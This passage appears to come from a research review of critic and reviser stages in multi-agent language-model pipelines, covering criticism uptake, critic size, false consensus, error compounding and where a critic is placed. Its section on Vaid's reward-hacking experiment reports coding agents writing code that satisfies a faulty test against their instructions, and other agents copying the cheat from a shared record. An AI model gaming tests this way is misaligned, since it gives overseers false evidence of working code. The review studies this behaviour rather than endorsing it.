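Comparing the first two rows on workflows, where both critics reviewed 100 tasks, is the fairest test of tone. Removing the adversarial language did not help. The harsh critic was somewhat better at finding bad cells than the fact-checker and the checklist, on 100 tables each. The collaborator's 27.2 points look better still, but they come from only 20 tables.

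The number of comments may matter more than their tone. The checklist critic raised about three points per task instead of 23.5, which gave the generator far fewer invented faults to act on. But it did worst of all on missing values, where it wrongly rejected 66.3% of valid answers. This was because its checklist included whether the proposed value appeared in the table, and a correct replacement for a missing value often appears nowhere else in the table.

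The label on an agent's work can also change a critic's tone. When the work was labeled as coming from a "Data Cleaning Workflow Generator", the critic tended to call the workflow mostly sound and offer minor suggestions. When the same work was labeled as coming from "Agent A", the critic rejected faulty steps outright. The workflow score was 2.2 points higher with the neutral labels, but that difference could easily be chance.

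### When the reviser ignores a true criticism

A reviser can also respond too little to criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising models to solve olympiad mathematics problems. One was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, an executor wrote an answer, and a critic approved it or sent it back with comments. The executor could return the same answer after reading the comments. In the other system, three models discussed a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission. A separate marker then graded the answer, and either system could try again after a failure.

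They ran both designs on 4,181 problems with gpt-oss-120b, and on a sample of 835 with Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| | Pipeline, gpt-oss | Discussion, gpt-oss | Pipeline, Gemma | Discussion, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections that were justified | 86.1% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 72.2% |
| Valid criticisms followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% | 9.2% | 74.2% |
| Valid criticisms followed by a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% | 0.9% | 17.4% |
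| Correct at first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% | 43.4% | 38.3% |
| Correct after retries | 85.2% | 89.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |

With gpt-oss-120b, the pipeline's critic was right more often when it objected, but the executor usually kept its own answer. In one case, the critic supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

The pipeline repaired fewer answers than the discussion partly because it changed fewer, but its changes were also less often correct. About 15% of changed answers were correct in the pipeline, compared with 31% in the discussion (the third row divided by the second). Having three models work on the new answer may have helped the discussion.

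Ignoring criticism also helped when the critic was wrong. The pipeline kept 92% of the correct answers that the critic objected to, compared with 71% in the discussion.

The Gemma results are a reason not to treat uptake as a goal. The discussion acted on far more of the valid criticisms and repaired far more errors after receiving them, yet it was less accurate overall. Yang, Jiang and colleagues accept that uptake cannot predict which design will do better across model families.

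Criticism also cannot explain most of the gpt-oss pipeline's gain. A single model with no critic got 57.4% right at first submission, about 640 fewer problems than the pipeline. The pipeline's critic gave 5,253 valid criticisms, but at a repair rate of 5.1%, fewer than 270 of them led directly to a correct answer. The planning stage and the extra computation presumably produced much of the remaining gain.

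Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. The first required the executor to acknowledge each criticism explicitly. Uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could comply by adding a sentence of acknowledgement without changing its answer. The second change placed the criticism directly in the text the executor was working from. Compared with the original pipeline, final accuracy rose to 86.3% but uptake fell to 22.7%, so the accuracy gain is hard to attribute to greater uptake.

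It is still unclear why revisers fail to act on good criticism. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents the problem in models that include Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick. Its experiments ruled out the reviser's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. *Feedback Friction* suggests training revisers to make better use of criticism and critics to give more effective guidance.

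On longer jobs, models may also overlook evidence that nobody has turned into a criticism. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents' failed runs on many-step tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. About 63% of failures therefore had unused evidence. The pipeline results suggest that models can also fail to act on an explicit criticism, even though it should be harder to miss than a line in a log.

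### Accepting the criticism and still getting it wrong

A reviser may accept that an answer is wrong but be unable to correct it, so the amount of information in the criticism matters. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), an automatic checker compared a model's claims with a database and gave the model the correct fact whenever it found an error. The model then repaired between 80% and 97% of the flagged errors, whether they concerned a chemical formula, the energy needed to form a compound or the symmetry of a crystal.

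Another detector could only signal that a value looked unreliable. After its warnings, 46% of the new answers were correct, and the rest were often new guesses at a value the model had never learned. The two detectors flagged different errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the fact. Still, it makes sense that supplying it would help, since a reviser that receives the correct value only has to copy it. Overall improvement then depends mainly on how many errors the checker catches. For formation energies, the checker caught only 19% of errors, and the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%.

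At the other extreme, Nilayam and colleagues found that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong. They used no separate critic and counted any changed answer as a detected error, even if the change came from a slip or a new calculation. The figures therefore show how risky it is for a model to change its answer with little guidance. They are weaker evidence about a reviser that has a specific, correct criticism.

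The rate was highest for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions. Models also differed greatly in how readily they changed an answer. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 9.15% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.26%, although their initial accuracy was similar.

Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, which would make nearly all the wrong revisions miscorrections, but at least one of their results doesn't fit. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, about a third of its changes produced a correct answer, yet accuracy fell by two points. Even more correct answers must therefore have become wrong or unreadable, so damage was probably a larger part of the problem in that test than they suggest.

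### Which of the three models needs to be large

If applying a criticism is difficult, the reviser may need to be more capable than the critic. Yang, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation*, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the size of the generator, critic or reviser while keeping the other two at 32 billion. The first three columns below show the difference between the best and worst scores as each model's size varied. The last shows how much a 0.6-billion-parameter critic added compared with revision without comments, averaged over all generator sizes.

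| Task | Generator's size | Critic's size | Reviser's size | Gain from tiny critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| Speeding up code | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 |
| Adding a sentence to a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each task is scored differently. In every row, the critic's size mattered least and the reviser's most. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the critic's size again mattered least, but the generator's size mattered more than the reviser's for summaries, logic puzzles and code, so the safer conclusion is that both the generator and the reviser need to be capable.

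People then graded a sample of 50 criticisms from the smallest critic and 50 from the largest. The smallest critic's comments were less complete but not much more likely to mislead. On logic puzzles, 64% of its comments contained no misleading advice, compared with 70% for the largest critic. The largest critic's advantage was mostly that it identified more errors, as in the earlier scheduling example, and the reviser did not always use the extra information.

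A reviser that is too small can make a draft worse. With a generator and critic of 32 billion parameters, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size scored below the first draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made the draft worse. In 41 of them, the criticism was not misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the small reviser followed misleading criticism that the 32-billion-parameter reviser ignored.

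A capable reviser changes only what the criticism requires and filters out criticisms that are wrong. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini kept its answer after 15 of 18 false rejections, but it still accepted some of the critic's confident mistakes. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, for example, the critic gave a formula without justification that produced 42 instead of the correct answer, 38.

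### Why a tiny critic helped and a larger one did nothing

In Tanveer's experiment, a critic with eight billion parameters changed none of 100 answers, yet in another experiment a critic with only 0.6 billion helped on five different tasks. The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could help explain the contrast.

The first difference is in the critics' instructions. Tanveer's critic could accept a solution, and it accepted 98 of them. The critics in Yang, Harris and colleagues' study did not have that option. The logic-puzzle critic was prompted to give feedback "to fix the errors", and the meeting reviser was prompted to correct the errors in the plan.

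The two studies also differed in when they revised drafts. Tanveer's reviser worked only after a rejection, so with the weak critic it had just two chances to improve anything. The other study's reviser worked on every draft and, with 32 billion parameters, could detect some faults on its own. Revising every draft is riskier when most drafts are already right.

The results also use different baselines. Tanveer compared the weak critic with leaving the draft alone, while the gains in the table above are over a reviser that had to change the draft without any comments, which may itself have done harm. On the story task, removing the tiny critic hurt results more than shrinking the generator from 32 billion parameters to 0.6 billion, so revision without comments probably did badly there. Yang, Harris and colleagues also state that the tiny critic improved on the first draft in all five tasks,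 but the gains they cite are over revision without comments.

The tasks differ too. Even a small model can compare a meeting time with a list of available hours, but few parts of an olympiad solution can be checked so simply. Summaries and logic puzzles also received partial credit, so fixing one of several faults could raise the score.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The prompt alone can change a critic's output a great deal. Tanveer's weak critic returned mostly empty text until its prompt was shortened, after which it wrote fluent approvals.

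In the other study's code task, the worked example in the critic's prompt includes a criticism of a slow operation that appears in the original code but not in the draft under review. A critic of any size that imitated this example might describe the original program's weaknesses, which could be one reason critic size mattered so little on this task.

The results support using a cheap critic when its checks are simple and a strong reviser comes after it, but not using one to decide which outputs pass on hard problems, where its approval may be no evidence that an output is correct.

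### A critic for the critic

Instead of relying on the reviser to filter out bad criticism, a pipeline can have a second critic examine the first one's review. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, designed a version for programming, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

1. The main agent writes a piece of code.
2. A reviewer examines the code and writes a review.
3. A second critic, in a fresh session, looks for false objections in the review and for bugs that the reviewer missed.
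4. The reviewer responds, and the two continue until they agree or reach five rounds. Nobody changes the code during this exchange.
5. If they agreed at once that the code had no flaws, the process ends. Otherwise the main agent edits the code and a new review begins.

Keeping the code fixed while the critics argue means that a mistaken objection can be withdrawn before it does any damage.

On 105 programming problems, this arrangement solved 87%. A single reviewer reached 77%, the same as no review, and two independent reviewers reached 75%. A system with three independent reviewers and a fourth model to combine their reports reached 82%. The second critic may not account for all of the improvement, because the main agent edited its code only once after the single review, while the new arrangement allowed repeated rounds of editing. On 500 real software issues, the main agent scored 75.2%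 when it could decide when to call the reviewers, compared with 71.6% without them.

The design did worse when its output was a code review. Qiu and Gill had it comment on 100 proposed code changes, and a GPT-5.2 judge compared its comments with those of human reviewers. Its F1 was 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with several doubtful ones, and the critic agreed with them all and added another. In a second case, the critic raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. Qiu and Gill use the term "false consensus" for models agreeing without enough evidence.

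They responded by changing only the prompts. The second critic now had to choose one of three verdicts:

- It agrees with the review, and the reviewer keeps every point.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a point, and the reviewer revises that point.
- It disagrees but has no code to cite. The reviewer must then find code that confirms the bug, or code that refutes it and drop the point.

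F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods Qiu and Gill compared. Their rule resembles the evidence rule that helped in data cleaning, but it applies to an argument between critics before the reviser sees anything. They wrote it after studying failures on the same benchmark and report no test on new examples, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. The judge may also have marked down valid comments that no human reviewer made.

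In one software issue, from the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart's axes wrongly erased the settings that hide certain labels. Patches from other methods restored the settings after the reset had erased them, and failed the tests. The reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the second critic caught it, and the main agent changed the reset itself. Its patch passed the tests and was less than half as long as the others.

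The other issue was a request for one new option in the astronomy library Astropy. During planning, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately. The question was reasonable but outside the request, and the second critic did not object to it on those grounds. Acting on it led the main agent to remove a stable setting, add a function nobody had requested, and fail the tests. A single agent without reviewers had passed them with a smaller patch.

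Adding more critics does not reliably prevent false consensus. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system for finding security flaws in which some critics are instructed to refute each reported flaw. In one case, more than 80 agents, including these critics, unanimously endorsed a reported flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

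## How errors grow from stage to stage

Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, each of which gets its output wrong 5% of the time. If errors occur independently and any one of them ruins the final result, the pipeline succeeds in 0.95¹⁰ of runs, or about 60%.

Now add a critic and a reviser after every stage. If they repair 60% of the errors and do no damage, the error rate per stage drops from 5% to 2% and the pipeline succeeds 82% of the time. Damage quickly eats into that gain, because 19 of every 20 outputs that reach the critic are already correct:

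| Correct outputs spoiled at each stage | Accuracy of one stage after review | Success over ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95.0% | 60% |
| 0% | 98.0% | 82% |
| 2% | 96.1% | 67% |
| 3.2% | 95.0% | 60% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 50% |

In symbols, the chance of success after n stages is

[A(1 − f d) + (1 − A) r q]ⁿ

where A is the accuracy of a single stage and the expression in brackets is the accounting identity from earlier. Adding stages changes the size of a critic's effect but not its direction. A critic that spoils 5% of correct outputs costs each stage less than two percentage points, and over ten stages that becomes a loss of ten.

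This arithmetic doesn't justify checking at every handoff. If a single critic at the end repaired each error with the same 60% chance and spoiled 2% of correct final results, about 81% of runs would succeed, compared with 67% for ten gates, because correct work would risk damage once instead of ten times. The case for gates depends on the possibility, which the formula leaves out, that errors become harder to find or repair as the work moves on.

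### What the arithmetic assumes

Errors tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks cause no errors and the other half cause errors at 10% of stages, the average error rate is still 5%. But a ten-stage pipeline then succeeds 67% of the time, rather than the 60% expected if every task had a 5% error rate, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. Multiplying average success rates across stages therefore tends to underestimate how often a long pipeline succeeds.

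Later stages may also remove an error, for example by leaving out a false figure or correcting it. If they removed 40% of errors without any critic, the ten-stage pipeline would succeed about 74% of the time.

Errors may shrink along a chain when each model can see the original task. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score (0 is best, 1 is worst) fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The researchers also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. In 54.6% of cases the next model corrected or weakened a false claim, and in 7.3% it made the claim worse. In another 15.2% it deleted a claim or introduced an error into a correct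 one, which may be why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The fall in the score is weaker evidence than it looks. Jamshidi and colleagues' averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama's answers might have scored better in any position. A single model working alone also had slightly higher factual accuracy (0.792) than the three-model chain.

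### Following a false figure through a pipeline

In the financial pipeline from the start of this reference, by contrast, each model received only its predecessor's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures, two or three in each of 140 tasks, right after the Researcher finished, to see what happens to an error there. A program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Analyst, Writer and Reviewer then worked as usual.

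Two detectors examined the text after every stage. One was GPT-4o, which flagged suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without source documents. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original output, allowing a difference of 1%.

| Text examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the number matcher | Flagged by at least one |
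|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 points. More than half of that drop came at the first handoff, where the Analyst turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. To question a growth rate, a critic has to work back to the two figures behind it. The last handoff made little difference because the Reviewer mostly edited.

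Some of the undetected errors may no longer have been in the text, although Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors invisible. The table's percentages are all shares of the original 346 errors, including any that had dropped out. In a later experiment with a different model, only about 61% of the planted errors reached the final report when nothing checked them. If a similar share disappeared here, much of the fall in detection reflects figures that the Analyst or Writer had left out, and GPT-4o may have been no worse at spotting the rest. The number matcher still flagged two-thirds of the errors in the finished report, so the evidence needed to find those errors had not been lost.

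Stronger models detected more of the errors in the Researcher's raw figures, from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. False percentages were the easiest to detect, with 71% to 98% caught, compared with 49% to 86% of false dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar argue that the task itself limits detection, because reasoning cannot expose a plausible false figure without a source to compare it with. The Boeing error in their own example, about 13% too high, is smaller than any dollar error they planted, so the models would probably have missed subtler errors more often. They give no false-alarm rates for the model judges, so it is hard to know how useful an 87% detection rate would be in practice.

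### Gates at every handoff against a check at the end

The third experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the final stage, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
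| Planted errors replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar describe timing as the only difference between the two checked versions, and conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. Their design doesn't support that conclusion, because the gates passed corrections to the next model, while the final check could only detect errors. The final check left the report unchanged, so its 2.3-point advantage over no check can only be variation between runs. The experiment shows that correcting errors works better than only noting them. To test timing, the final check would have needed a reviser too.

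Early correction may well still be better. A gate that fixes Boeing's costs before the Analyst begins prevents the false growth rate and the invented supply chain problem, while a reviser at the end would have to find and undo all three errors. The experiment doesn't measure the size of that advantage.

The gates were programs, not language-model critics. They compared numbers with reference values, accepting differences of up to 2%, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Few pipelines have reference values to check against. Without them, a language model at the same handoffs would have had to rely on source documents or its own judgement, and would have raised more false alarms and done more damage. The fall to 16.2% therefore shows what is possible when verdicts are nearly perfect.

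Even with such verdicts, in 87 of the 266 cases the false figure disappeared but the next model failed to use the right one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality rating. Part of the difference in ratings must be noise, though, because the unchecked pipeline and the one with a final check produced reports in the same way and still differed by 0.28 points. The rating also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than a correct one with a number missing.

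### Three gates that missed the same errors

Singh and Pawar go on to predict how many errors a pipeline of any length will let through. They treat the pipeline as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of escaping the next gate depends only on its current form (raw figure, calculation or prose) and not on its history. The chance of escaping every gate is then the product of the separate chances. The gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, so the formula gives

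0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106,

or 10.6% escaping all three.

They compare this prediction with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final reports and attribute the gap to rounding and changes of unit. But the 16.2% leaves out errors that passed all three gates and later dropped out of the text. In all, 23.1% of errors passed all three gates, more than twice the prediction.

The first gate flagged 261 of the 346 errors, and the other two together caught only 5 of the 85 it missed. The first gate had already flagged most of what the second one flagged. The blind spot of Gutiérrez's formula also appears in this simple program. If a number appears in units that the matcher can't read, a second matcher of the same kind will probably miss it too, so multiplying the escape rates of similar gates makes a pipeline look much safer than it is.

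The third gate's low rate of 10.7% also needs a second look. Singh and Pawar take it as proof that errors become nearly impossible to recover once they are in prose, and call a gate at that point a poor use of resources. By then, however, few errors remained to be found. Dividing the errors flagged at each gate by those still present in the text gives a rough correction:

| Gate after | Flagged, of all planted errors | Still present in the text | Flagged, of those present |
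|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

Errors in prose seem harder to catch. The share caught drops from about three-quarters to two-fifths, but the errors left by that point were presumably the difficult ones.

The material a gate checks work against matters as much as the gate's position in the pipeline. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) studied pipelines that retrieve documents and then reason over them in several steps. A check that tests only whether a step follows from the previous one will pass an inherited error, because the step does follow. In the Boeing example, the 8.3% increase was the correct result of the wrong calculation. Mishra's system instead compares each step with the documents retrieved at the start. It detected 89.4% of these inherited errors, with 5.3% false alarms,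 and reduced their spread by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for detectors that examined only the final answer. That comparison may share a flaw with the financial one, since a detector that runs after the last step can hardly stop an error from spreading through the earlier ones.

Comparing everything with the first documents means that if the best-ranked document is wrong, every later step that agrees with it will pass. Mishra therefore adds a second reference, a summary of the top three documents, but this helps only if the other two don't repeat the mistake.

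### Do teams of models multiply errors by 17?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working without checks amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These often-quoted figures are amplification factors, and reading them as error rates leads to badly overestimating both the danger and the benefit of checking.

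The study itself is unusually well controlled. It covers 260 configurations, made up of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five ways of organising them and six sets of tasks, with two sets omitting one model. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
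- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion.

All five had the same tools and the same average budget for reasoning, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation.

The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of the tokens, or pieces of text, in the records of each run. They estimate how much extra work failures of coordination created. For the share of tasks that ended in failure, Kim, Gu and colleagues define a separate factor, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give even lower values for three of the four teams:

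| Arrangement | Factor from the run records | Tasks solved | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Failures could not have risen seventeenfold, because the single agent already failed at 53.4% of tasks. Even a team that failed at every task would have raised failures by a factor of only 1.87. In a statistical model of all 260 configurations, the factor from the run records had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658).

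Checking appeared to reduce factual mistakes. Teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The centralised team lost track of facts it had already established in 8.3% of its work, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Numerical errors that build up through rounding and unit conversion fell less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% to 18.3%, and rose to 26.4% in the hybrid team. These differences cannot be credited to checking alone, because the teams also divided the work and shared information differently.

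Fewer factual mistakes didn't lead to more finished tasks overall, perhaps because communication used up the budget. A centralised team took about 28 turns where a single agent took 7. Results also varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the last, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. One agent looked up a recipe, another inspected an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

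Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the break-even condition, because a better generator leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct output to spoil. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the 45% pattern their most robust result. However, their model represents it as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and that interaction became uncertain once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The simpler finding that tasks that are easy for a single agent are also easy for teams stayed significant.

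### Failed checks in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of complete runs to see what had gone wrong, whereas the experiments above planted errors or counted final scores. Six experts read 150 of these records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, poor coordination between agents, and verification. On a small sample, three experts agreed strongly on which labels applied (κ = 0.88, where 1 is complete agreement). OpenAI's o1 model, which had agreed fairly well with the experts on a test set (κ = 0.77), then labelled 1,642 runs from seven systems.

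*Maat* (2026) notes that the published percentages for the categories vary because they changed between revisions of the paper by Cemri and colleagues. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown that attributes 44.2% of failures to system design. That matches the total in the latest revision, so the other figures in the breakdown probably come from there too. Verification accounts for 23.5% of failures. Missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2% of all failures and checks that passed wrong work make up 9.1%, which leaves about 6% for runs that stopped too early.

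Better critics would not necessarily prevent nearly a quarter of failures, because when a check passes wrong work, an earlier step has already failed. Even a perfect check needs a reviser who can fix the errors it finds. Changing who makes the final decision can sometimes help. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, and its product officer could end a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive final approval, the success rate rose by 9.4%.

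Most of the runs used GPT-4o or models of similar age, but the same problem occurs with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the list to agents carrying out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. Checks that passed wrong work appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for gpt-oss-120b. No other kind of failure separated the two groups as clearly. Some of that gap follows from the definition, since a failed run is more likely to contain wrong work for a check to pass. The successful runs also show that many errors that get past a check don't make the run fail.

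In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures in multi-agent runs were silent, meaning that the system finished normally but returned a wrong result. A program that looks for crashes and error messages would have missed them. When several models judged the same failures, they classified them differently, so percentages from machine-labelled runs are best treated as approximate.

In a multi-stage pipeline, one unchecked handoff may be enough to cause a failure that goes unnoticed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

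The list of failures from Cemri and colleagues fits systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents that keep private information and work for different people. This setting rules out some failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, and introduces others that shared-workspace systems don't have.

### Cheating that spreads after a critic rejects it

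An error can spread as an example, as well as through a later stage using it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could be honest and fail, or cheat by making its code return whatever the faulty test expected. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

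When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic test. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing a cheat wrote their own code rather than copying the text.

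In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. After each cheat, the next agent saw it in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway.

This experiment does not show how much of that 34% came from seeing the cheat, because it had no comparison group with an empty record. Elsewhere, between 0% and 44% of agents cheated without seeing any cheat. The 44% came from agents whose instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Better evidence comes from experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. In these, 96% of agents copied the cheat when the record marked it as accepted, and 68% still did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

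Approval therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Vaid suggests that the record also shows the next agent how to cheat. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, and the cheat is working code that passes it. If the cheat was rejected, the next agent learns that the approach is unwelcome but can still see how to do it. Marking an output as rejected in a pipeline therefore does not keep it from the next stage.

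Explaining the problem worked better than labeling it, provided the explanation came early. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a message in the team's chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, and the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A similar note in the record, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

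Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Independent errors would not produce this pattern. The opening arithmetic therefore underestimates the errors here, because one bad output raises the error rate of every agent that can read it.

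The cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem with an empty record, agents that had earlier been shown an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

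This evidence covers only one kind of programming problem, and deliberate shortcuts may spread differently from honest mistakes. Vaid does not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it, which is the most important question for designing a gate.

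## Where in the pipeline the critic is placed

A critic can examine the plan before work starts, the output of each step, an agent's actions while it is still working, or the finished result. Early in the pipeline, a critic has little evidence to go on, but its feedback can still change everything that follows. Evidence accumulates as the work proceeds, and all of it is available by the end, but some of the work may then be hard to redo or impossible to undo.

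| Position | What the critic sees | What it can still change | Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The task and the intended steps, but no results | The whole run | Every stage follows a bad plan | A worse plan replaces a sound one |
| Each step | The work so far and the newest step | That step and all later ones | Later steps build on the error | The reviser may spoil a correct step, and the risk recurs at every step |
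| A run in progress | The record so far and often the next action | The next action, before it takes effect | A harmful action goes ahead | An agent that was on course changes direction |
| The finished output | The complete result, sometimes with the record | The result, but not actions already taken | The error reaches the user | The reviser may spoil a correct result |

Singh and Pawar's gates checked each step. *RingMoClaw* (2026), a research system for satellite imagery, combines positions by having a critic review the plan, the data and the results. A plan's score depends most on how serious the main remaining obstacle is, and the score for results depends most on whether the task is complete.

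### Reviewing the plan or the final answer

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) compared a critic at the start with one at the end. The agent analysed data on gene activity in individual cells to answer 50 open-ended questions based on published findings. The plan critic commented on the agent's draft plan. The end critic read the analysis when the agent was about to stop, and could ask for more work. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 against the published finding. On a sample of 25 answers, its grade was within one point of the experts' median in 24.

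| Model running the agent | No critic | Plan critic | End critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

The scores are averages over three runs. The plan critic lowered both models' scores. The end critic brought gpt-oss-120b much closer to Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 2.58 without a critic. The three-run averages give an improvement of 15%. The abstract of *HeurekaBench* reports an improvement of up to 22%, which comes from a single run.

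To find out which answers had changed, Panigrahi and colleagues took one run and grouped the questions by their score without a critic:

| Score without a critic | gpt-oss-120b, no critic → end critic | Qwen3, no critic → end critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or below | 1.32 → 1.91 (30 questions) | 1.20 → 1.48 (33 questions) |
| Above 2, up to 4 | 2.79 → 2.98 (16 questions) | 2.66 → 2.09 (13 questions) |
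| Above 4 | 4.55 → 4.85 (4 questions) | 4.67 → 3.64 (4 questions) |

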